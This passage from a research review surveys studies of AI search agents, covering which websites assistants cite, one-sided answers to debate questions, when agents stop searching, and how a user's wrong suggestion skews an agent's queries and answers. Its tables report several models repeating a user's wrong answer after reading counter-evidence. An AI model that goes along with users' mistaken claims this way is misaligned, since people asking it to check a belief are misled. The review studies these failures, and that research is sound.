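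Some of the differences in preferred websites could arise because users ask each assistant different things. To rule this out, Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company through its API, and the preferred websites still differed.

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences with 11,000 queries from Natural Questions. It compared the 100 websites that each system cited or listed most often. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, shared 68% of these websites with Google's ordinary results, while GPT-4o mini with web search shared only 25%. GPT-4o mini relied much more on encyclopedias and news agencies, and took almost nothing from social media. This selection might provide better sources for a question about wages, but it could leave out the most relevant ones for a question about how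 people experience a new law.

The assistant then cites only some of what it finds. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 20%, DeepSeek 34% and Grok 2%. The cited pages tended to come from more popular websites than the search results as a whole. Assistants also draw on pages they don't cite. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of the claims in an answer were supported by a page the assistant had retrieved but not cited, depending on the assistant and the setting.

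*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) concludes that an answer can display several references without drawing on a broad range of sources. It also finds that two systems can give similar answers while showing different sources, so an audit has to measure answers and sources separately.

### One-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant audit of the final step, from sources to answer. It tested nine AI search and deep-research systems on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions based on ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments on both sides of public controversies. The audit used a language model to split each answer into statements and label each one as for, against or neutral towards the position implied in the question.

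An answer was *one-sided* if it didn't contain at least one statement for and one against. It was *overconfident* if it was one-sided and got the top score of 5 for confident language. The model's confidence scores agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators on 100 answers, with a correlation of 0.72.

The table gives the results for six of the systems as of 27 August 2025. The last column is the average number of statements in an answer multiplied by the share that were relevant to the question, so it is only a rough guide. The last two columns cover all 303 questions.

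| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Sources listed | Relevant statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 18.3 | 124 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 57.2 | 24 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 7.7 | 7 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 13.5 | 14 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 33.2 | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 3.6 | 5 |

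Every system gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. Perplexity's ordinary search version did so on over 83% of them, and more than 90% of its answers used very confident language. Copilot was almost always one-sided but never overconfident, so a cautious tone doesn't mean that an answer covers both sides. A long list of sources doesn't mean that either, since You.com listed seven times as many as Perplexity's deep-research mode and was one-sided equally often.

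Length explains part of the difference between systems. If each relevant statement independently has an 80% chance of supporting the implied position and a 20% chance of opposing it, an answer with three such statements will be one-sided 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), while an answer with 24 will be one-sided less than 1% of the time. The two systems with the fewest relevant statements, Gemini and Copilot, were the most one-sided. But lack of space can't explain why GPT-5's deep-research mode left out one side more than half the time, since its answers averaged well over a hundred relevant statements.

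The wording of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the one-sided answers. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An agent that lists reasons is doing what the user asked, and GPT-5's deep-research mode gave one-sided answers to questions worded to favor opposite sides of the same debate. The percentages of one-sided answers therefore reflect both poor source coverage and excessive agreement with the user, and they would probably be lower for neutral questions. But a single opposing sentence is enough for an answer to avoid the one-sided label, so some of the answers that passed may have been badly unbalanced.

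Later audits cover related problems but don't repeat this test on newer systems. *SourceBench* (2026) used DebateQA, another set of contested questions, and scored answers on their range of perspectives and on whether they acknowledged a dispute. The quality of the sources largely determined the range of perspectives. But answers with diverse content didn't always acknowledge the dispute, so a reader could get material from both sides without learning that informed people disagree.

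Huang and colleagues compared the tone of GPT-4o mini with and without web search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of its text without search and 1.5% with it. Turning on search made the model sound more confident, without any retraining. Their queries were mostly short and factual, so the extra confidence may often have been justified, but it would be harder to justify on a contested question.

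### Other causes of narrow coverage

The instructions a company gives its model also affect how often the model searches. Amani and colleagues swapped the search instructions in the system prompts of two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5.3. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched in response to 634 of 1,000 prompts, compared with 478 when it had GPT-5.3's. GPT-5.3 searched in response to 140 prompts with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's, so the model mattered more than the instructions. The experiment didn't examine what the models searched for.

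The prompt can also change the queries an agent writes. The agent in *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) trains on the same questions as Search-R1 and also learns from a reward for short answers, but its prompt asks for several different queries at each step, so it can search more widely than Search-R1 in a single turn. The prompt suggests paraphrases, subquestions and extra keywords, which are all ways to find the same answer, but it doesn't ask for queries that might contradict that answer.

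Report length varies greatly between products, and longer reports have more room for different positions. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 research requests to four commercial systems. Perplexity's reports averaged about 1,200 tokens and Gemini's about 9,200. A judge model rated the reports' comprehensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4, giving Perplexity 3.16, Gemini 3.65 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.80, although Qwen's reports were much shorter than Gemini's. Extra length seems to help only up to a point. Fan and colleagues note that deep-research systems often rely on a few sources and repeat their content in several sections, which makes a report longer without widening its coverage.

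### Query variety during training

None of these query studies or answer audits compares a model before and after short-answer training, so they can't show what causes narrow searches and one-sided answers. A few training studies come closer because they track how varied an agent's searches are.

Agents trained on similar questions can write quite different queries. *SE-Search* (2026) compared three such agents and found that queries averaged about 90 characters for Search-R1, about 65 for AutoRefine and about 50 for its own agent, whose training encourages short queries about one thing at a time. *SE-Search* also describes its agent's queries as more diverse. Similar queries tend to return redundant results, so an agent that varies its queries will usually see more of what is available.

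Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained several agents on the same 45,000 short-answer questions, with up to 32 turns per question, and tracked the number of unique queries during training (*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*). The number stayed flat or fell for AutoRefine and another agent, ReSeek. AutoRefine's training eventually collapsed, and the agent made fewer than one search per question on average.

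Their own agent, SARL, wrote more unique queries as training progressed. During training, SARL reviews its search after giving an answer and lists which parts of the question still lack evidence. If it finds a gap, it can search again and revise the answer. It gets a bonus when the answer is correct after the review and a penalty when the review turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The whole reward still depends on matching a short reference answer, and no part of it is for varied queries. So training on short answers can make an agent's queries either more or less varied, depending on the rest of the method.

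*KARL* (2026) compares the same model, GLM 4.5 Air, before training and after one and two rounds of reinforcement learning. It counts the unique documents the agent retrieved over successive queries. The tests were BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, and TREC-Biogen, which asks biomedical questions that need a written answer with references. The number of unique documents increased with training, even though the reward didn't directly encourage this.

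This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always narrows a search. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on short answers alone, because both tests resembled tasks that KARL had trained on, and one of them calls for longer answers. Counting documents also doesn't measure what they contain, so Agent A would score well if each of its queries found ten new pages about job losses.

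## When search agents stop searching

A search agent has to judge from what it has found so far whether it still lacks something. An agent that maximised a short-answer reward would stop once another search was unlikely to raise its chance of matching the reference answer. Real agents may follow cruder rules, and counting an agent's searches doesn't reveal which rule it follows.

Suppose three agents are asked which band the singer of Mother Love Bone was in before. Each searches twice and answers "Malfunkshun". The first remembers the name Malfunkshun, looks for a page that links the band to Andrew Wood, and stops when it finds one. The second always answers after two searches. The third works out that it needs the singer's name and his earlier band, and stops when it has a source for both.

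An outcome reward does not distinguish between the three agents, but they would behave differently on the minimum-wage question. The agent that looks for confirmation would stop at the first study that supports its guess. The agent that counts its searches would stop after two, whatever they returned. The agent that lists the information it needs would do better only if its list included studies on both sides.

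### Early answers before and after training

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of DR Tulu, come closest to a before-and-after comparison in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* Their benchmark, SeekBench, examines each step of a search as well as the final answer. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they treat as the starting point for training, once with plain instructions and once with worked examples in the prompt. They also ran four agents trained to search by reinforcement learning on question answering.

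The agents produced 28,493 runs on seven sets of short-answer questions, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the results of every search, and results counted as good evidence if they were both clear and sufficient to answer the query. On 190 runs, its labels agreed fairly well with human experts' labels.

| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but never answered |
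|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain instructions | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Overall, the trained agents answered without good evidence in 35.3% of runs, far less often than the same kind of model without the training. These early answers were usually wrong. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence. On short-answer questions, reinforcement learning seems to have made agents less likely to answer too soon, the opposite of the suspected effect.

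Search-R1 has a low rate of answering too early partly because it sometimes doesn't answer at all. In 18.7% of its runs, it found good evidence but never gave an answer, about six times the rate of the untrained model.

Shao and colleagues also report that the trained agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. This figure comes from a separate analysis of when agents answer, and they give no matching figure for the untrained or prompted model. They also don't explain how it fits with the 35.3%. They describe the trained agents as marginally better than the other two at waiting for good evidence. So the 76.5% suggests that trained agents often answer too early, but it isn't evidence that training taught them to.

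The labels may overstate the trained agents' improvement because GPT-4.1-mini judged each set of results against the agent's query, without seeing the user's question. If an agent searches for the Mother Love Bone member who died, a page that names Andrew Wood counts as good evidence, although the agent still doesn't know his former band. If the agent answered at that point, it would not count as answering early. Agents that ask for one fact at a time can meet this standard more easily than an agent that types in the whole question, so part of the improvement may come from how trained agents word their queries.

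### Do trained agents gather better evidence?

Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes agents good at gathering evidence. They measured how quickly each agent got from poor results to good ones. ASearcher, the most accurate agent, recovered fastest, and DeepResearcher was the slowest of the trained agents. Across agents, refining a query or following it up with a new one led to good evidence soonest, while repeating it barely helped. But the measure also counts a run as recovered if its final answer is correct, so it partly overlaps with the accuracy score.

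In a second experiment, the researchers gave Search-R1 the evidence that the untrained model had collected and asked it to write the answers without searching. Its F1 score was about 37.0%, compared with 33.5% for the untrained model and 39.3% for Search-R1 when it did its own searching. More than half of the gap between the two models therefore seems to come from how they turn evidence into answers, rather than from what they find.

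It is also hard to tell from an agent's reasoning why it stopped searching. In an average run, the search results supported 27% of the prompted model's reasoning steps but only 8% of Search-R1's. Yet Search-R1 answered without good evidence less than half as often as the prompted model. The scoring is strict, and a step like "I should look up his earlier bands" counts as unsupported because it states no fact. Even so, a model can apparently get better at waiting for evidence without getting better at describing what is still missing.

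In one run, ReSearch was asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It retrieved a page stating that the comedian Jack Dee had won, then wrote that it still had to find out the winner, and kept searching before it gave the right answer. In a count of queries, these extra searches would look like cross-checking, as would Search-R1's search for McComb's location in the perfume question. None of them tested the answer, so a rise in searching during training is weak evidence that an agent has learned to check its work.

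### Making an agent continue

If an agent stops too early, making it continue should improve its answers. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They prompted the models to break each question into follow-up questions and search for each one, with a limit of eight rounds. They didn't train either model to search.

Their method replaces the agent's stopping decision with a check on the evidence. It starts with a list of claims that a complete search would support. For the Mother Love Bone question, the list might include the claims that Andrew Wood died shortly before the release of "Apple" and that he had earlier belonged to Malfunkshun. A separate model compares every retrieved sentence with every claim, and the search can end once each claim has a match.

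The 7-billion-parameter agent almost always stopped by itself before reaching the limit. On 511 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, it stopped before the evidence covered every claim. Roh and Han reran those questions and made the agent continue until it had evidence covering every claim or reached the limit. Exact match rose from 0.162 to 0.323.

The gain seems to come from finding the missing facts. Exact match rose by 26.2 percentage points where the longer search reached full coverage, but by only 2.7 where it didn't. Making the agent use all eight rounds didn't help further. It scored 0.311, slightly below its score when it stopped at coverage.

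The smaller agent, by contrast, searched too much. It used up its search budget on 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset. Stopping it at full coverage cut its searches on HotpotQA by 45%, while exact match went from 0.306 to 0.297. That difference may be noise, though the test couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points. So two models from one family, given the same kind of prompt and no training in search, made opposite mistakes. An agent that stops too early after short-answer training may therefore have done so before the training.

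These tests made it easy for a longer search to succeed. Each question came with a small pool of paragraphs that contained the supporting facts, and the claims in the main tests came from the dataset's annotations. When the claims came from the question alone, the method still helped the larger agent almost as much, but it saved the smaller one only 18% of its searches on HotpotQA. When the smaller agent searched all of Wikipedia instead of the small pool, the evidence covered the question in 6.4% of cases, down from 67.6%. On the open web, an agent that kept searching until it had full coverage might often run out of budget first.

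### Judging the results and acting on them

An agent may also judge its search results useless and fail to act on that judgment. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that sometimes stopped working and returned a paragraph that belonged to another question. Each agent could take at most eight actions, including giving its answer. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the exchange would not affect the real run.

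The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most of them kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, but it answered only one of those questions on its own. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right. It already knew many of the answers, so searching further didn't help.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find out what does make agents stop. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to take its fifth action. If its decision depends on the evidence, it should be more likely to give up on the tool when every result so far has been useless than when one was useful. If its decision depends only on how many turns it has taken, the results should make no difference. Without help, none of the four open models became more likely to answer when every result had been useless, though Claude Sonnet 5 did to some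 extent.

Some of the models clearly timed their answers to the action limit. When the prompt told the three smallest open models that they had eight actions, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the eighth if the search tool was failing. With a limit of sixteen, they typically answered on the sixteenth, made about twice as many searches, and were no more accurate. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt helped only some models, and only partly. All the models did better with a failing tool when the surrounding program enforced the rule by removing the search option after five useless results.

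The same tests included Search-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B, which come from the same model family. When the search tool never worked, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions, and kept searching until it reached its search limit on 45%. Qwen2.5-7B answered 156 of 300 questions, at least half of them by its second action, which amounts to at least a quarter of all the questions. The two models seem about equally likely to answer almost immediately.

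Search-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B differed more after a long series of failures. Once they had judged five results in a row useless, Search-R1 answered on 29 of 165 questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 122. Training may have made Search-R1 readier to give up on a bad source, or the difference may come from the prompts, which weren't the same for the two models. Search-R1 also called 89% of the working tool's results useless, so its judgments are weak evidence of what it had noticed. At the same step of a run, it was no more likely to answer after a longer failure than after a shorter one. Short-answer training apparently didn't teach it to use the evidence when deciding whether to stop searching and answer.

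Reasoning mode, a setting unrelated to search training, had a much larger effect. When the tool never worked, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with the mode on, compared with 11% with it off. With the mode on, when the first two results were useless and the rest were sound, it answered before seeing any sound result on 47% of questions. A commercial assistant that stops early may do so because of a setting like this.

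### Searching an invented future

Tests based on Wikipedia make it hard to tell whether an agent found an answer or remembered it. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They wrote 1,608 questions about future events involving real clubs, companies and celebrities, and had a language model act as the search engine.

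One question is whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund gets more playing time out of players under 21 who move directly between the two clubs in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons. The invented world contains seven relevant facts, including the ages of two fictional players, their transfer dates and the minutes they play (1,830 for Dortmund and 540 for Manchester United). The simulated search engine reveals at most one fact per search, and only if the query is about one thing. An agent that types in the whole question gets vague commentary.

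In one test, models answered 67% to 91% of the questions correctly when given all the facts, but did much worse when they had to search for them. The table shows the share of relevant facts each agent found, and how many searches it made on easy questions (up to five facts) and hard ones (eleven or more).

| Agent | Correct | Facts found | Searches, easy | Searches, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 38.6% | 34.9% | 5.8 | 12.0 |
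| GPT-5 | 33.2% | 19.2% | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 6.4% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.4% | 12.3% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4% | 9.7% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 7.4% | 5.1% | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Since each search can reveal only one fact, an agent needs at least eleven searches to find everything on a hard question. Qwen3-32B stopped after about two, the same number as on easy questions. Even perfect queries would have left it without most of the facts, so it must have stopped too early. GPT-5 searched more on hard questions but still averaged fewer than eleven searches. It also got a third of all the questions right while finding less than a fifth of the facts. Some questions offer a choice between two names, and an agent that correctly guesses "Dortmund" on one of them gets full marks however little it has found.

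Poor queries also kept coverage low. When Chen and colleagues explained to Qwen3-32B how to ask about one thing at a time, it found 24.0% of the facts and its accuracy rose to 27.2%, though it still made fewer than three searches per question. Stopping was not always a mistake, however. MindWatcher, from the same team, found almost nothing new after its sixteenth search, and an agent whose queries have stopped working has little reason to continue unless it can write better ones.

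These results can't show how training affects when agents stop searching, because Chen and colleagues didn't test any model both before and after training. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent built for long searches, made more than twice as many searches as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model of the same size, and found fewer facts. But the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of search training.

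### When no answer marks the end

All the questions in these tests have a known answer, and Shao and colleagues removed some that arguably don't, so that agents wouldn't get credit for speculation. One asked who developed the CPU. A search agent could answer "John von Neumann" and match the reference answer, while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer because the search results mentioned several people without identifying one as the developer. Removing such questions is sensible for a benchmark with reference answers, but they were also the ones where confirming a candidate answer gave an agent the least reason to stop searching.

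To apply Roh and Han's method to an open-ended question such as the minimum-wage one, someone would have to list, before the search begins, the claims a complete search should cover. If the agent wrote the list itself and started from the assumption that raising the minimum wage reduces employment, it might list job losses in restaurants, in shops and among teenagers. It could find support for every claim and pass the check without reading a single study that found no losses. The check can detect that an agent stopped before completing its own plan, but not that the plan was one-sided.

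The closest test of stopping on open-ended work is *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven coding agents either a change to a program or a report of a gap in its documentation, and asked them to update the documentation if necessary. A single change can affect several pages, and many different edits can be acceptable, so the researchers scored the work with detailed rubrics. In an audit of 1,267 edits, the agents stopped at the first plausible place to make a change in 30.1% of cases, leaving other affected pages out of date. In 33.1%, they missed decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead.

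This resembles an agent that reports the first good study it finds and leaves out the rest of the debate. But the agents searched a fixed set of files, not the web. They included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which go through many kinds of training. Liu and colleagues tested only the finished agents, so the behavior could have come from any part of that training or from the software that runs the models.

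## How a wrong suggestion from the user changes the search

An agent may get a candidate answer from its memory or its first results, but often the user supplies one. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examines 11,000 health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. About 23% of the messages asking about treatment were leading questions, which name a treatment and ask whether it will work. About a third of the conversations with a treatment inquiry included at least one leading question.

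A leading question does no harm if the treatment it suggests is a good one. Two clinicians judged 75 of these questions, and both considered the suggested treatment inappropriate in 18 (24%). Multiplying that figure by the share of treatment inquiries that are leading suggests that about one treatment inquiry in twenty leads towards an inappropriate treatment. The clinicians disagreed about another 18 questions, so the true share could be twice as high. Paruchuri and colleagues analysed only the users' messages, so their study shows that users often suggest answers, but not how often assistants go along with them. The logs are also in English, and some are years old.

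### Four ways to miss the correction

Suppose a user thinks that raising the minimum wage costs jobs, isn't sure, and asks an agent to check. A fair check would include the studies that find no job losses. The agent can miss them in four ways:

1. It writes queries that favour the suggestion, such as "evidence of minimum wage job losses".
2. Its searches return no counter-evidence.
3. Its results include counter-evidence, but it doesn't open the page.
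4. It reads the counter-evidence and still gives the answer the user suggested.

A one-sided query doesn't always produce one-sided results, because the search engine may still return counter-evidence. A balanced query can also produce one-sided results if the engine ranks the counter-evidence low.

The final answer looks the same whichever of these went wrong, but the fixes differ. Better queries won't help an agent that finds the right studies and ignores them. Researchers therefore need to record what the agent searched for, what it found and what it opened, and compare this record with one from a run in which the user suggested nothing.

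### A wrong name in an invented archive

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded all four stages. They built 1,000 fictional worlds and used 200 to test suggestions. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, each typically under 20 words long. One question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents written at the time credit Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and three later ones credit Maren Corvane. The other documents are irrelevant. Because the names are invented, no model could have learned the answer in training, and the researchers know which author each document supports.

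The agent has one tool that searches by keyword and returns up to three titles with short previews, and another that opens a document. It can use the tools eight times in total. In one version of the test, the user only asks the question. In the other, the user adds that they believe the author is Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check.

Xiao and Yu tested ten models, nine of which appear in the table. They excluded Claude Fable 5 from this comparison because it often returned empty responses, more often in one version than in the other. Each pair of percentages compares runs without and with the suggestion. The last column gives the share of runs that ended in a wrong answer naming the suggested author, counting only runs in which the agent had opened counter-evidence.

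| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Counter-evidence in results | Counter-evidence opened | Wrong author named after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
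| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, two of OpenAI's models, lost the most accuracy, and the loss occurred in the first two stages. Luna included Corvane's name, or its equivalent in the other worlds, in 14% of its queries without the suggestion and 79% with it. The share of Luna's searches that returned mostly documents for the wrong author rose from 40% to 84%. Sol's searches changed in much the same way. Sol seldom found counter-evidence, but when it did open some, it never gave the suggested answer.

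The keyword search tool probably exaggerates this effect. A query that contains "Maren Corvane" matches the documents that contain her name, so an agent gets one-sided results even if it only meant to check the claim. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for the suggestion from this keyword matching. On the open web, a search for a wrongly credited author might also turn up a page that corrects the mistake.

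Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, mostly failed at the third stage. The share of runs in which an agent opens counter-evidence is

(share of runs with counter-evidence in the results) × (share of those runs in which the agent opens it).

Without the suggestion, Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence in 0.755 × 0.77 = 58% of runs. With it, the share fell to 0.66 × 0.39 = 26%. If the suggestion had affected only the search results, the share would still have been 0.66 × 0.77 = 51%, so most of the fall came from leaving relevant documents unopened.

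When the user suggested a wrong answer, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened the counter-evidence about as often as they did without the suggestion, but were more likely to give the suggested answer after reading it. MiniMax M2.5 showed the same pattern, except that it opened the counter-evidence slightly less often.

The three Claude models with no detected loss could still be misled at the start of a search. In another test, Xiao and Yu kept the first page of results the same except for the order of two documents, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. The agent could use its tools only three times. Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when the wrong document came first. It never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened a document supporting the right one, but it did in 43% of the other 142. When the models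 got the full text of all the evidence at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The order of search results can apparently lead an agent to a wrong answer even if it handles users' suggestions well.

Following a suggestion also helps when the user is right. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by between 2.0 and 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. If a user is right with probability *q*, the expected effect of a suggestion on Luna's accuracy is

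30.5*q* − 43.5(1 − *q*) points.

This is positive only if *q* is above about 0.59, so on these questions Luna would gain accuracy from a user who is right 80% of the time and lose accuracy with one who is right half the time. A good agent would keep most of the gain without the loss, as the better Claude models seem to do.

### Telling an agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tried two extra instructions on six of the models. In one, they told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. In the other, they told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with runs that had the same wrong suggestion but no extra instruction.

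| Model | Search for evidence against the leading answer | Open a source for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Telling the models to search for opposing evidence helped four of the six, and Sol recovered nearly everything it had lost. This fits the earlier finding that Sol's problem was its queries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lost nothing and barely changed.

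With the instruction, MiniMax opened counter-evidence more often, by 7 percentage points, but became less accurate. GLM-5 opened counter-evidence hardly more often than before, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points, more than the suggestion had lowered it. The instruction must therefore have done more for GLM-5 than undo the suggestion's effect. GLM-5 had declined to name an author in about a fifth of its runs, with or without the suggestion, and it may have declined less often after the instruction.

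An agent that has seen only Corvane's name can satisfy the instruction to open a source for each candidate by reading just one document about Corvane. This may be why the instruction helped Luna less than the one to look for opposing evidence. Xiao and Yu treat both tests as exploratory, and the results show that a developer can't assume one sentence in the prompt will fix every model.

### Finding the page, opening it and using it

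Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used BrowseComp-Plus, which has much harder questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 real documents. The wrong suggestion, or hint, was usually an answer the same model had given without searching. They put it into the conversation as either the assistant's earlier guess or the user's claim.

Two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron, then searched for the answer. A tentative wrong hint raised the share of answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. But unlike the suggestion given to Luna, the hint didn't steer either model's search away from the correct answer. Both models found the pages containing it at least as often as they did without the hint. The first 50 pages Qwen3.5 retrieved with the hint differed by 63.9% from those it retrieved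 without it, about the same as the 63.8% difference between two runs without any hint.

Several differences could explain the contrast with Luna. Pagadala and colleagues' search engine matches texts by meaning instead of exact words. Their questions contain many clues, so a suggested name may make up only a small part of a query. Their agents were also different models and could search for up to 20 rounds. So a wrong suggestion can distort an agent's queries badly, but doesn't always.

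Qwen3.5 and Nemotron had trouble using what they found. When Pagadala and colleagues kept the wrong hint but raised the number of results per search from five to 20, the agents' recall (the share of answer-bearing documents that appeared in their results) rose by 8.6 percentage points. But the agents opened these documents no more often, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0). A larger gain is possible, but the agents seem to have left most of the extra documents unread.

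Pagadala and colleagues next put a page containing the answer at the top of the agent's first results. With or without a hint, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. The researchers also put a decisive passage directly into the agent's instructions, which raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage of the same kind. These tests used only about 25 questions per model, but the differences are large. The results suggest that failing to open the right page is a serious weakness even when nobody has suggested a wrong answer.

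Nemotron also sometimes searched for too long. In 19 of 51 runs where its instructions included the decisive passage, it searched until it reached the limit and then returned no answer.

To study the fourth stage alone, Pagadala and colleagues removed the search tool and gave four models passages that included the correct answer. In one version, the conversation contained a confident wrong answer from the assistant. In another, the user claimed to be certain of a wrong answer and asked the assistant to confirm it. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with giving the models the same passages without the wrong answer.

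| Model | After a confident wrong answer from the assistant | With an insisting user |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 |

Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% when the user insisted on a wrong answer, and it named the user's answer in about half of its responses. A wrong suggestion can therefore mislead Nemotron even when it doesn't have to find or open anything. The user's suggestion barely affected Qwen3.5 and Gemma when the correct answer was already in the text they were given.

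The 12.6-point fall for gpt-oss, one of OpenAI's open models, has a different explanation. When the user insisted, the model declined to answer 34 of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without a hint and agreed with the user on only 19. The request to confirm may account for part of the fall, because Pagadala and colleagues count "I can't confirm that" as an abstention even though the model hasn't been misled. They also note that the two versions differ in wording as well as in who makes the claim, so the table can't show how much the speaker alone matters.

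### Tests that a wrong guess will pass

An agent can also favour a candidate answer without any pressure from a user. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 game. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, that follow a hidden rule. The player guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they follow the hidden rule, and guesses again. Each model had 45 turns.

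Suppose the hidden rule is "any increasing numbers" and the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Every set that fits the guess, such as 8, 10 and 12, gets a yes because its numbers are increasing. The player could keep testing such sets forever and become more confident in the wrong rule. Testing 1, 2 and 3, which breaks the guessed rule, also gets a yes, which immediately shows that the guess is wrong.

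Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of tests that didn't fit the model's current guess by the number that did. Without special instructions, this ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across the eleven models. At 0.14, a model makes about seven tests that fit its guess for each one that doesn't. Models with higher ratios tended to find more of the rules.

Jhaveri and colleagues then borrowed two instructions from research on people. One told the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite. The other told it to look for two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. On average, these instructions raised the success rate of models using a reasoning mode from 42% to 56%. Results were mixed for models without a reasoning mode, and the two-rule instruction made those models slightly less successful.

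A test that fits the guess can still be useful. If the hidden rule were "even numbers below 50 that go up by two", then testing 100, 102 and 104 would fit the guess but get a no, which would show that the guess is wrong. Wason's measure works best when the true rule is broader than the guess, which Jhaveri and colleagues say is generally the case in their games. The ratio also doesn't explain all the differences in success. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

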